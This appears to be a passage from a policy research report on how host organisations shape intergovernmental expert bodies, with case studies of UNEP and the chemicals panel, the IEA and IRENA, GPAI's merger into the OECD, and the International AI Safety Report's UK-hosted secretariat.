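| IPBES | 143 governments | UNEP, in Bonn | 23 |
| International Resource Panel | A committee of 28 governments, the European Commission and UNEP | UNEP, in Paris | 7 |
| Global Environment Outlook | Meetings of governments, experts and other interested groups | UNEP, in Nairobi | No separate figure |
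| Ozone panels | The expert panels themselves | UNEP, in Nairobi | About 17 |

UNEP hosts both the Global Environment Outlook and IPBES, and its mission is the same in both cases, but it has much less freedom to influence the science at IPBES. For the Outlook, UNEP's executive director chooses the authors, with advice from a group of governments and stakeholders. At IPBES, experts elected by the plenary choose them. A host's influence is therefore hard to judge without knowing the rules for choosing authors and approving reports.

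UNEP's sample was less useful for choosing between UNEP and the WHO. All five bodies dealt with the environment, and UNEP was either the secretariat or a parent organisation for each. The paper named the WHO as a possible host but covered no body that the WHO hosted. UNEP was also advising on a role it might itself be given, though this does not make the comparison inaccurate. Governments that wanted to know how a health agency treats a scientific panel needed other evidence.

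UNEP described two main models, in which a panel has either parent organisations, like the IPCC, or a host that only provides services, like IPBES. The options for the chemicals panel included using either model with UNEP and the WHO, or with another intergovernmental organisation. UNEP also suggested that work requiring expert judgement might belong with an expert body instead of the secretariat.

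Under UNEP's proposal, the choice of host would have affected the panel's elected committees. UNEP suggested electing two bureau members and five scientific experts from each of the host institution's regions. The UN system that IPBES follows has five regions, which would produce a bureau of ten and an expert committee of 25. The WHO has six, which would produce a bureau of 12 and an expert committee of 30. The choice would also affect which countries compete for seats, because eastern Europe has its own group in the UN system but shares a region with western Europe in the WHO's. The IPCC already groups its bureau members by the WMO's six regions. A host's regional divisions can thus affect who supervises the science, even if its managers never discuss it.

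The chemicals panel was created in June 2025, according to *Quick Views*, a briefing by IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic pollution. The agenda of its first plenary, in Geneva in February 2026, included the secretariat's location, a trust fund and the panel's rules of procedure. Allan, Gutiérrez and Petersmann (2026) report that Kenya and Switzerland both offered to host the secretariat.

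Kenya's bid would place the staff near UNEP's headquarters, and Switzerland's would place them near the WHO's. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 2 February 2026* (2026), the head of Switzerland's environment office said the secretariat should be well connected and have enough resources, and argued that Geneva offered the right conditions. Delegates also debated the organisation of the meeting at length, including the use of the UN Environment Assembly's rules of procedure for the first session. UNEP's governing body thus supplied procedures for a panel that was meant to be independent, as it had for the admission of observers at the first IPBES plenary.

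The new chemicals panel made slow progress. IPBES was meeting at the same time, and IISD's *IPBES Launches Business and Biodiversity Assessment* quotes an analysis suggesting that IPBES might produce a report on pollution faster than a panel "currently lacking basic institutional arrangements". Late in 2026 the chemicals panel's rules of procedure were still in draft, and the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* was helping delegates prepare for the second part of the first plenary.

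## The International Energy Agency inside the OECD and the founding of a rival

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes statistics and projections that governments use to plan their energy policies. It has its own governing board but belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries that now also houses intergovernmental work on AI. In 2009 three IEA members led the founding of a rival agency because they thought the IEA favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. By 2025 the IEA was still part of the OECD, but American politicians were accusing it of favouring clean energy.

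### An agency with its own board

Heubaum and Biermann (2015), in *Integrating global energy and climate governance*, trace the IEA to the oil crisis of 1973, when members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, cut production and imposed an embargo. OECD countries competed for oil and hoarded it, which pushed prices up further. They created the IEA in 1974 to coordinate their response to any future shortage. Each member had to hold enough oil to replace 60 days of net imports, later raised to 90.

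The IEA describes itself as having been "hosted at the OECD". Under the OECD decision that founded the agency, which the IEA has published, the agency's executive director and staff are part of the OECD's secretariat but report to the agency's own governing bodies. IPBES and UNEP settled on a similar division nearly forty years later. The IEA's governing board, which makes its decisions, consists of officials with policy responsibilities in member governments, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA organization reflects autonomy, member consensus* (1999). At the time, the agency had recently moved out of the OECD's premises because the OECD needed the space.

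The OECD affects who can join the IEA. The IEA's *Membership* page lists 32 members and 14 association countries, and says a candidate for membership must belong to the OECD. China and India are outside the OECD, so they became association countries, without a vote.

The IEA is a useful comparison for scientific panels because it also gives governments expert judgements on uncertain questions, and its own staff write them. The IPCC deliberately kept its secretariat's staff away from the science, whereas the IEA's chief economist had editorial authority over its main yearly report, the *World Energy Outlook*. An IEA official told Heubaum and Biermann that member governments comment on reports but seldom interfere with the editing. If employing the staff gives a host influence over content, that influence should be easier to find at the IEA than at the IPCC.

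The comparison with the scientific panels has limits. The IEA has no elected scientists to choose authors and no plenary to approve a summary line by line. It also manages emergency oil stocks and openly recommends policies, so governments have reasons to stay or leave that have little to do with its analysis. It is much larger than the panels' secretariats, with around 250 staff and a budget of about $30 million, according to Downie (2021) in *Competition, cooperation, and adaptation*.

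### Why three members founded a rival

In January 2009, 75 countries founded the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in Bonn. Germany led the effort with Spain and Denmark, all founding members of the IEA. Van de Graaf's *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance* is the main study of their decision. He finds it puzzling because new organisations are expensive and slow to set up, so one would normally expect governments to adapt an existing one.

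Van de Graaf's explanation has three steps. First, influential groups within some member countries come to see the existing organisation as captured, meaning that certain states or industries steer it to their own benefit and it appears closed to change. Second, those countries' governments conclude that a new organisation would work better than further attempts at reform. Third, they can create one without the other members' consent. Van de Graaf calls this hedging because the dissatisfied governments stay in the old organisation while building a counterweight to it.

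Good evidence supports the first step. The German government thought that the IEA concentrated on large-scale energy supply and did not fully reflect the potential of renewables. Interest groups in Germany, Denmark and Spain saw the agency as a lobby for fossil fuels and nuclear power. The three countries may also have had commercial motives, since seven of the ten largest wind turbine manufacturers in 2007 were German, Danish or Spanish.

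The evidence that reform was tried and failed is weaker. Van de Graaf reports that proposals to change the IEA's governance and to spend more on renewables all failed. But a representative of one member state told him that reforming the agency "was never really considered, either out of practicality or out of ideology". Hermann Scheer, the German politician who campaigned longest for IRENA, proposed a separate solar agency as early as 1990. At least some of the founders seem to have wanted a new organisation whatever the IEA did.

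The third step took years. Scheer and a Green colleague got a commitment to IRENA into Germany's coalition agreement in 2002. But when Germany hosted a conference on renewables in 2004, the 154 governments there adopted a declaration that did not mention IRENA. In 2007 Germany stopped looking for consensus, appointed three special ambassadors and sought support from one government at a time. Once other countries could no longer prevent the agency, they joined it, partly to influence it. By March 2013, 26 of the IEA's 28 members had signed IRENA's statute, including the United States, which had opposed the idea.

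Van de Graaf's argument depends on how people perceived the IEA. Governments that believed it was captured would have had a reason to build a rival even if they were wrong, and they would not have built one in response to capture that nobody noticed. The founding of IRENA is therefore evidence of distrust, but little evidence of whether the IEA was biased. Claude Mandil, a former head of the IEA, argued that agencies devoted to a single type of energy were the greater danger, because they become lobbyists for it.

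IRENA employs its own staff, so it has no host institution, but its host country has been important. Germany wanted the headquarters in Bonn and offered about $11 million. The United Arab Emirates, a large oil producer, offered $136 million over six years and won. In 2010 several governments, including the United States and Japan, withheld promised money over what they considered financial mismanagement, and the Emirates largely made up the shortfall. The interim director-general, Hélène Pelosse, resigned that October and accused the Emirates of pressuring her and bugging her office. A member of IRENA's administrative committee rejected her accusations and said she had made missteps, such as saying on the website that she opposed nuclear power.

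In *A place in the Sun?*, Overland and Reischl (2018) found that Germany and the Emirates provided most of IRENA's voluntary contributions in its first years. They also note that IRENA argues for renewables without arguing specifically against fossil fuels or nuclear power. This restraint suits the Emirates, but an agency with about 150 member states might well have adopted it anyway.

### Were the forecasts biased?

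Critics of the IEA based much of their case on its projections for wind power. In 1998 the agency projected that the world would have 47.7 gigawatts of wind capacity by 2020, but it reached that level in 2004. In 2002 the agency raised its projection for 2020 to 104 gigawatts, which the world passed by the summer of 2008. The Energy Watch Group, a coalition of politicians and scientists based in Germany, publicised these errors and accused the IEA of blocking a global switch to renewables.

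These projections were far too low, the second even after the agency had more than doubled its figure. But Heubaum and Biermann point out that other forecasters also underestimated how much capacity would be built, including the World Bank, the US energy department and the European wind industry's own association. The wind association had no obvious reason to play down wind power. Most forecasters probably failed to foresee how quickly the technology would improve and how much governments would support it.

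The IEA could still have had a bias of its own on top of the general error. Testing for one would require comparing its errors with those of other forecasters over many years and checking whether it overestimated coal, gas and nuclear power. Two projections for a single technology cannot settle the question. Method matters too, because a projection that assumes no new policies will usually be too low for an industry to which governments keep adding subsidies.

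### The efficiency partnership at the IEA

In the same year, the Group of Eight and several large emerging economies set up the International Partnership for Energy Efficiency Cooperation (IPEEC) and placed its secretariat in the IEA's headquarters. IPEEC had a separate budget and did not answer to the IEA's governing board. Some people told Van de Graaf that IRENA could have had the same arrangement.

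A likely reason governments treated renewable energy and efficiency differently is that renewable energy groups distrusted the IEA, while efficiency had no comparable industry campaigning for its own agency. The IEA's mandate does not explain the difference, because its basic aims included both energy conservation and the development of alternative sources, according to its official history.

IPEEC had its own budget and lines of accountability, but it did not stay separate from the IEA for long. The IEA established its own efficiency division, which grew from a handful of staff to around 20 in a few years. Downie, who interviewed 68 national and international officials, attributes much of this growth to competition with IPEEC for funding and attention. In 2020 IPEEC disbanded and its functions moved to a new Energy Efficiency Hub at the IEA. IPEEC's members may simply have wanted to avoid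 paying for duplicate work. Still, even a hosted body that takes no instructions from its host can lose its purpose if the host starts doing the same work.

### How the IEA changed

The IEA began giving renewables more attention around the time IRENA was founded. In September 2008, four months before the Bonn conference, it turned its small renewables unit into a division with nine analysts. Downie describes such changes as partly a failed attempt to prevent IRENA's creation. In 2011 the agency set up an advisory board from the renewables industry, and in 2014 it published a roadmap showing how solar power could become the world's largest source of electricity by 2050.

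Van de Graaf suggests that the new rival may have made the IEA more responsive, though he says a causal link is difficult to show. Overland and Reischl are more sceptical, because interest in renewables was rising worldwide at the time and could explain both IRENA and the changes at the IEA. Germany had formally presented its proposal for IRENA earlier in 2008, so the timing of the new division gives some support to the idea that the IEA was responding to it, but it is harder to credit IRENA with everything that followed.

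Heubaum and Biermann put more weight on changes among the members and staff. All the member countries were expanding renewables or planning to, and had to deal with climate change at home. Permanent contracts at the agency were rare, and most staff left within five or six years. Their younger replacements usually had more experience with climate policy. An IEA official said that the agency might not have recruited them for that reason, but that they changed the agency's expertise. Hiring can therefore shift the agenda even if neither the host nor the governing board intends it.

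The agency's leaders also influenced its agenda. Fatih Birol, then chief economist, controlled the *World Energy Outlook* and used it to campaign against fossil fuel subsidies and for action on climate change. He had worked as a statistician for OPEC, so his background would have been a poor guide to his positions. Downie notes that the governing board had not changed the agency's formal goals since 1993, when it added environmental protection and economic development. Those goals were broad enough for Birol and his colleagues to change the agency's emphasis without a new mandate.

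### The dispute over scenarios

The *Outlook* presents several scenarios, each describing how energy use might develop under particular assumptions. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, explains the three main ones:

| Scenario | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Current policies | Governments do only what they have already put into law or into force |
| Stated policies | Governments also carry out firmly developed plans |
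| Net zero by 2050 | The world does what is needed to limit warming to 1.5°C by 2100 |

The IEA's choice of scenarios is part of its agenda because it determines which futures governments and investors consider. The IEA dropped its current policies scenario in 2020, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group that criticised the decision. The agency later reported that a path to net zero would need no new investment in oil, gas or coal. Some US Republicans said its projections of an early peak in oil and gas demand discouraged investment. In 2025 Republicans in Congress backed a bill to withdraw American funding from the agency, according to CleanTechnica's *IEA Focus On Clean Energy Gives US Officials Heartburn*.

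In November 2025 the IEA brought back the current policies scenario. According to Carbon Brief's article *IEA*, that year's *Outlook* discussed this scenario in detail before any other and listed it first in the data tables. *IEA Puts ‘Poison on the Menu’ But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario* (Beer, 2025) described "intense pressure" from the Trump administration. Bill Hare, head of the research organisation Climate Analytics, said that President Trump had pressed the agency to resurrect a "zombie scenario". Birol, quoted in New Energy World, gave a different reason, saying that governments' policies now "diverge substantially" and that policymakers needed a framework for comparing them.

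Both explanations are plausible, and they are hard to separate because both involve the United States. It was pressing the agency, and it was also abandoning climate policies, which made it riskier to assume that governments would carry out their plans. The IEA could have had a sound analytical reason to restore the scenario and still have chosen that year and that place in the report to satisfy Washington.

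The concession was limited. Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) reports that oil demand still stops growing before 2030 in the stated policies scenario, and that renewables grow faster than any other major energy source in every scenario. The agency kept the net zero scenario but slightly reduced its outlook for renewables, citing changes in American policy.

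At a meeting in Paris in February 2026, Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, praised the agency's "first steps" but said the United States would leave if climate continued to dominate its work. Birol replied that the IEA was data-driven and non-political. The same week, the British government promised another £12 million for the agency's clean energy programme. In September Wright repeated the threat, saying "We're either going to reform the IEA or we will leave the IEA". The United States provides about a quarter of the agency's funding, according to *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026), a Reuters report in Offshore Engineer.

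Two months later, the IEA published its 2026 *Outlook* with the same three main scenarios, including net zero. It also added a case in which governments' response to the Hormuz crisis, a severe disruption of energy supplies, made oil and gas use fall faster. The agency's leaders had evidently not accepted Wright's view of their core mission. This fits Hawkins and colleagues' theory that an agent has more freedom when its principals disagree. Britain and the United States were using money to press for opposite things, and the agency could give each of them part of what it wanted.

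### The host, the mandate and the members

The influence of its members explains the changes in the IEA's agenda better than the influence of the OECD does. The agency took up renewables as its members did, and it restored a scenario when a member that paid a quarter of its budget was demanding changes. That member openly tried to use its funding to change how the agency framed its subject, whereas the shortages at Codex and UNSCEAR delayed work. The accounts of the dispute show no role for the OECD.

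The founding mandate probably had more effect in the early decades. Reviews that Downie cites found that the main divisions set up in 1974 hardly changed for thirty years. Staff organised around oil emergencies would learn more about oil markets than about wind turbines. But the mandate and the choice of host had the same origin, since OECD countries were then the main oil consumers and wanted an agency to protect their supplies. The agency's early emphasis on oil is therefore weak evidence that the OECD shaped its work.

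The IEA also did not simply follow the OECD on subjects they shared. In 2009, the Group of 20 asked the two organisations separately for an analysis of fossil fuel subsidies, along with OPEC and the World Bank. The IEA and the OECD combined their models for some of the work, but Downie's interviewees described all four organisations as competing for the attention of the same governments.

The OECD's clearest effect came through its membership. The IEA worked mainly with OECD countries and had little experience of training and technical assistance in poorer ones, which gave IRENA's founders a practical argument for an agency open to every UN member state. Still, IPEEC, whose secretariat worked from the IEA's headquarters, included large emerging economies that could not join the IEA.

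## The Global Partnership on AI at the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) brings governments and outside experts together to work on the responsible use of AI. The OECD hosted its secretariat from 2020 and merged GPAI with its own AI work in 2024. The OECD remained the host but gained much more authority over GPAI's reports, so comparing GPAI's topics before and after the merger is a rough test of whether a host with more authority changes an agenda.

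### From a panel to a partnership

In June 2018 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced plans for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, whose analysis would "guide AI policy development". Its proposed mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, suggested themes such as privacy, trust, the adoption of AI, the future of work, and human rights, but did not list severe accidents or catastrophic misuse. The Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) outlined a draft structure with an "independent Secretariat" for administrative help and a yearly meeting of experts that would produce a report.

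The draft dates from May 2019, the month the OECD adopted its AI principles. *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019) reports that the United States was among 42 countries that approved them. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. They are accompanied by five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and job training.

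The principles originally treated risk mainly as something to manage in each AI system. A system should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable safety risk". Those who build and run it should keep checking for privacy, digital security, safety and bias problems. This approach can cover very serious harms, but it does not direct attention to dangers that the general advance of AI might create for society.

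The United States was at first the only G7 country to refuse to join the French and Canadian panel. White House officials feared it would damage American technology firms, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020). They changed their minds in May 2020. White House chief technology officer Michael Kratsios said that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of AI, according to The Public's Radio's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*.

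Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the fullest account of GPAI's history, says the panel became a "partnership" because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. It also says the United States supported placing the secretariat at the OECD and suggested basing GPAI on the OECD's principles. Neither was clearly a condition of joining. Macron had announced the OECD's role in October 2019, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, seven months before the United States joined. France and Canada may have hoped that choosing the OECD would win over the United States, but they also welcomed the legal and administrative convenience.

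As with the IPCC, the United States chose which host to support partly based on how it expected the host to influence the body's work. It wanted GPAI to coordinate closely with the OECD's AI work, so later similarities between their agendas could reflect American wishes as much as the OECD's influence.

GPAI began work on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union as members. The *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set up four expert groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. In it, the members also asked the experts to study how AI could help with COVID-19.

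### The secretariat and the centres

Two national centres, not the secretariat, supported the experts' work. One in Montreal helped the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and one at Inria, a French national research institute in Paris, helped the other two groups. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) limited the secretariat to serving the governments and the steering committee, and excluded it from "any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. Other OECD staff had more access because the OECD was a permanent observer. They could attend meetings of any GPAI body and contribute to the substance of the discussion, but not to decisions. GPAI's publications had to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD.

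Like the IPCC's technical support units, the centres depended on national funding, but they stayed with the two founders instead of moving to other countries every few years. Japan later added a third centre, in Tokyo.

Brookings argues that this arrangement made other members feel that Canada and France controlled GPAI. The arrangement also made funding difficult, because governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover and caused GPAI to lose its early momentum.

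The Brookings account favours the merger, often praises the OECD, and dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early, but GPAI's own documents support parts of it. The 2022 terms asked members to fund the secretariat in equal shares but called the payments voluntary. By 2024 each share was €54,000 a year, which would have given the secretariat about €1.6 million if all 29 members had paid. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, though GPAI's centres also had national funding.

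The experts also thought that governments were not involved enough. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022, they mainly asked for a stronger relationship with member governments, and they asked each government to consider which projects it would like to adopt. Their outgoing chair, Joanna Shields, wrote that GPAI needed to empower its experts: "We need to trust them, listen to them".

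Part of the trouble was disagreement about GPAI's purpose. According to Brookings, many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy. The 2018 mandate made this a reasonable expectation. But the United States and some large European countries insisted that officials would make policy and set norms in places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should provide practical tools. The 2022 terms adopted these governments' view, limiting GPAI to work on the application of AI "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". The terms also excluded work on national defence.

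Shields still wrote about GPAI's role in setting standards and shaping policy. One expert group recommended that governments consider either a formal framework for regulating AI or guidelines for industry.

The limit on GPAI's mandate also protected the OECD's existing work on AI norms and policy. The terms invited the OECD to take part in every expert group so that GPAI would not duplicate that work. Governments wrote this rule, so it is not evidence that the OECD's managers imposed it, but it did make GPAI fit its work around the OECD's.

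The OECD also moved into the practical work that governments had wanted from GPAI. With technical advice from its own expert network, ONE AI, it produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems, a project for tracking AI incidents and a collection of tools for making systems trustworthy. Brookings says this record attracted experts who wanted their work to have an effect. IPEEC, the energy efficiency partnership, had faced similar competition from the IEA, which eventually took over IPEEC's functions.

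### How the merger came about

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members tried and failed to negotiate a replacement that year, so they extended the arrangement to 30 June 2024. A working group then offered them two options, described in the merger's governance document (GPAI, 2024). They could keep GPAI's structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or combine GPAI with the OECD's AI work under GPAI's name. They chose the second option on 7 March 2024.

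The timing favoured the OECD, because members would have had less than four months to find another host. GPAI's secretariat, which the OECD housed, also drafted the merger proposal at the members' request, as one would expect from Johnson and Urpelainen's account. But members had the draft revised several times, adding guarantees about the role of the centres, control of the budget and the equal status of countries outside the OECD. Their representatives approved the final text on 26 June, and ministers then had two days to object.

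The OECD (2024) announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi in early July. It brought together 44 countries, six of them outside the OECD. The new rules differed considerably from those of 2022:

| Matter | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Experts and the incoming chair proposed themes; ministers approved them | The plenary of member governments adopts a work programme; ministers give general direction |
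| Government decisions | Two-thirds majority if anyone objected | Consensus |
| Steering body | Six government and six expert representatives, with some decisions of its own | Governments, centres, expert group co-chairs and other stakeholders, with no power to decide |
| Reports | Experts ran the projects and approved the results | The OECD secretariat drafts with the experts' help; the plenary approves |
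| Choice of experts | Governments appointed them; experts could nominate themselves | Governments nominate them; the secretariat may invite others |
| Money | Equal shares from members | Mainly the OECD's core budget for AI; €20,000 a year from members that do not pay into it |

Governments have the final say on priorities, and any one of them can block a decision. But the secretariat now outlines reports, writes the full drafts and proposes the design of databases. It also coordinates the experts and can invite people it thinks are missing. OECD employees can therefore influence GPAI's work by drafting documents and inviting experts, which the old rules largely prevented them from doing.

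GPAI's members approve its budget together, but their equal status is limited because that budget is part of the overall OECD budget and GPAI operates under OECD rules. The OECD was arranging for nationals of all GPAI members to be eligible for secretariat posts.

The merger combined GPAI's four expert groups with six from the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI). The secretariat was to consult the steering group and look for gaps and duplication among the ten groups. Experts had held half the seats on a decision-making committee, but they lost those seats. The co-chairs of the expert groups can speak in the plenary but cannot vote.

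Experts can still run projects outside the official programme, with or without help from the centres. These projects must use a separate "affiliated" brand and cannot receive money from GPAI's budget. The secretariat tells member governments about each proposal, and the governments have three weeks to comment. The centres keep their national funding, so they can still support work that the plenary has not commissioned. The experts therefore kept some freedom to choose subjects, but only for work without GPAI's full authority.

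Only two months after the merger, Brookings forecast that it would solve GPAI's problems with its structure, budget and mission. Brookings argued that experts would gain a direct route into the OECD's policy recommendations. This is roughly what many of them had wanted, although they now have less control over the reports. According to a GPAI declaration, ministers meeting in Belgrade later in 2024 were still supporting efforts to "drive consensus on its new model". They also confirmed the partnership's name to remove "any ongoing uncertainty".

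More countries have joined since, including Malta and Saudi Arabia. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists 46 member countries, the European Union and more than 500 experts.

### What the experts studied before and after

GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026 and named the projects they most wanted the partnership to pursue. The summary by the meeting's co-chairs lists them (GPAI, 2026). The table shows these projects alongside the experts' priorities for 2022 and the subjects of the OECD's own groups just before the merger.

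| Source of the list | Topics |
|---|---|
| GPAI's experts, 2022 | The environment, health and education; human rights; data sharing and privacy; workers' participation; small firms' use of AI; the effects of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) on society |
| The OECD's expert groups, 2024 | Data and privacy; an AI index; risk and accountability; AI futures; AI incidents; computing and climate |
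| GPAI's ministers, 2026 | Data on AI policies, computing capacity and investment; reporting under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct; AI agents; tools for trustworthy AI; a policy toolkit; agriculture |

GPAI's agenda now looks more like the OECD's. Its work has come to include the OECD's database of national policies and catalogue of tools, while the experts' earlier emphasis on workers and data rights is missing from the ministers' list. These changes are the best evidence that the host affected the agenda, and they are what one would expect when an organisation's employees take over the drafting. But the lists are not strictly comparable, because experts wrote the first and ministers the last. Some expert groups may still be studying subjects that the ministers did not mention.

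GPAI seems to have given severe risks from advanced AI slightly more attention after the merger, from a very low starting point. None of its four original groups dealt mainly with these risks, and the closest item among the experts' 2022 priorities was the work on foundation models. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023) described the experts' task as understanding "advanced AI systems" and encouraging their safe deployment, so the change in emphasis had begun before the merger.

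The OECD's group on AI futures gave the merged body a place to discuss such risks. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* describes a meeting of this group that Emerj's chief executive attended in November 2024. Some participants worried that humans could lose control of advanced AI systems, but most were reluctant to make this a near-term priority. The article gives one person's impression of one meeting, but if it is accurate, the reluctance came from the participants themselves. The article does not suggest that OECD staff discouraged the subject.

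Two items on the 2026 list could bring in more work on severe risks: the analysis of AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, and the Hiroshima code, a voluntary set of commitments under which developers of advanced AI report on their practices. The G7 created the code and the OECD runs the reporting, so governments were at least as responsible as the host for putting the code on the agenda.

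Governments use GPAI and the OECD to promote both AI adoption and AI safety. G7 leaders named GPAI as a partner in a plan to help smaller companies adopt AI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that in 2026 G7 ministers planned talks with the OECD and a network of bodies that evaluate advanced AI, to make methods of assessing its risks easier to compare.

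The OECD probably bears little responsibility for the low priority of severe risks in GPAI's early years. Canada and France had left these risks off their list of themes in 2018, when they still planned an independent secretariat. The two countries also paid for the centres that supported the expert groups until 2024. OECD staff could join the groups' discussions, but the experts proposed the projects and approved the results. The OECD's principles may have reinforced the focus on responsible use, since every GPAI member had to endorse them or an identical text. But most of GPAI's founders had already approved those principles as OECD members before founding GPAI.

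## The International AI Safety Report inside a national institute

The International AI Safety Report assesses what the most advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks. It has no plenary, and its main host is a British government institute. In February 2025, about two weeks after the first full edition, the government renamed the institute and narrowed its focus. The second edition, published a year later, also covered fewer risks. Comparing the two editions tests whether a host's priorities affect an assessment.

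### From the Bletchley summit to a regular report

In November 2023 the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support a report on the science of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that the UK had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher in Montreal, to chair the report and would set up the secretariat. The report would summarise existing research within a "narrowly defined scope" and make no policy recommendations.

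The same month, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a research team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute would test advanced models, carry out safety research and house the report's secretariat. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) also said that ministers expected the institute's research to inform the report. According to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Bengio also sat on its advisory board, along with the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

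Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, two short updates that autumn and the second full edition in February 2026.

### Who decides and who does the work

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the interim report and the first full edition:

| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| Chair | Decides the scope, the choice of writers and the final wording |
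| Writers | Draft the report |
| Expert advisory panel, with nominees from about 30 countries and, by 2025, the UN, EU and OECD | Comments on drafts and can have its disagreements printed |
| Secretariat | Handles the recruitment of writers, convenes the panel, coordinates edits after its comments and advises the chair |
| UK government | Commissions the report, provides the secretariat and owns the copyright |

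The chair has much more power than his counterparts at the IPCC or IPBES, where governments approve the summary line by line. The AI report's panel cannot block a sentence, although many of its members are government officials. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) reports that Ireland's representative used the right to dissent to complain that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative".

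The secretariat has no formal power over content, but its duties give it some opportunity to influence the report. It advises the chair on which writers to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. It also coordinates the edits that follow the panel's comments. These tasks involve it more in the text than the IPCC's secretariat is involved in IPCC reports.

Accounts differ on who made the rules. Pouget and colleagues write that the UK established them unilaterally, while the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says the chair and the panel agreed on them. Both could be true if British officials wrote the rules and the panel accepted them. The rules called for a review before any further reports. By July 2025, the web page that holds them, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), had a new list of panel members but no revision of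 the rules.

The UK government also says that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is too strong if it means that they had no effect at all, since officials on the panel commented on drafts, as did companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. More plausibly, no government could dictate the text. In the foreword to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that the UK's agreement to the writers' complete independence was important to him.

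The report's staff are split between the UK institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works. The first edition, in January 2025, listed eight people at the UK institute and two at Mila. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) listed eight and five that November, and the second edition listed nine and five in February 2026. Both of the Mila staff from the first edition were still listed in the second, but only three of the UK institute's eight were. Much of the secretariat's experience of producing the report may therefore be in Montreal.

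The lists do not give duties or hours, so they cannot show which team has more influence. Mila's role resembles that of the IPCC's technical support units, which often work in a co-chair's institution. The November update's two lead writers and 11 other writers worked independently or for universities, research institutes and think tanks, and none listed the UK institute as an employer. So British officials help organise the report but do not seem to write it.

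### Money and the search for a permanent host

The UK government also pays for work in Montreal. A DSIT procurement notice records a contract with Mila for delivery of the 2025/2026 report, awarded directly without open competition. Mila's staff are outside the British civil service, but at least some of their work depends on UK government money.

The UK presented its role as temporary, saying in January 2025 that it would provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* adds that talks at the UN, in the network of national AI safety institutes and in other forums would inform the choice, but it sets no deadline. When the second edition came out, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International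 AI Safety Report, 2026) still placed the secretariat in the UK institute.

Since then, the British government appears to have reorganised the ministries responsible for AI. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), is addressed to an AI minister in the Cabinet Office and a new department covering business, innovation, science and trade. The institute may therefore have a new parent department, which could bring different priorities.

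### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state for science, renamed the host the AI Security Institute. The UK government announced in a press release that the institute would also have a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

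It is unclear how much the institute's work changed. Kyle insisted that it would not change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and Fortune quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying it had focused on security from the start. The founding document does not fully support Hogarth's claim, because one of its four priorities for early testing was societal impacts, which included biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination.

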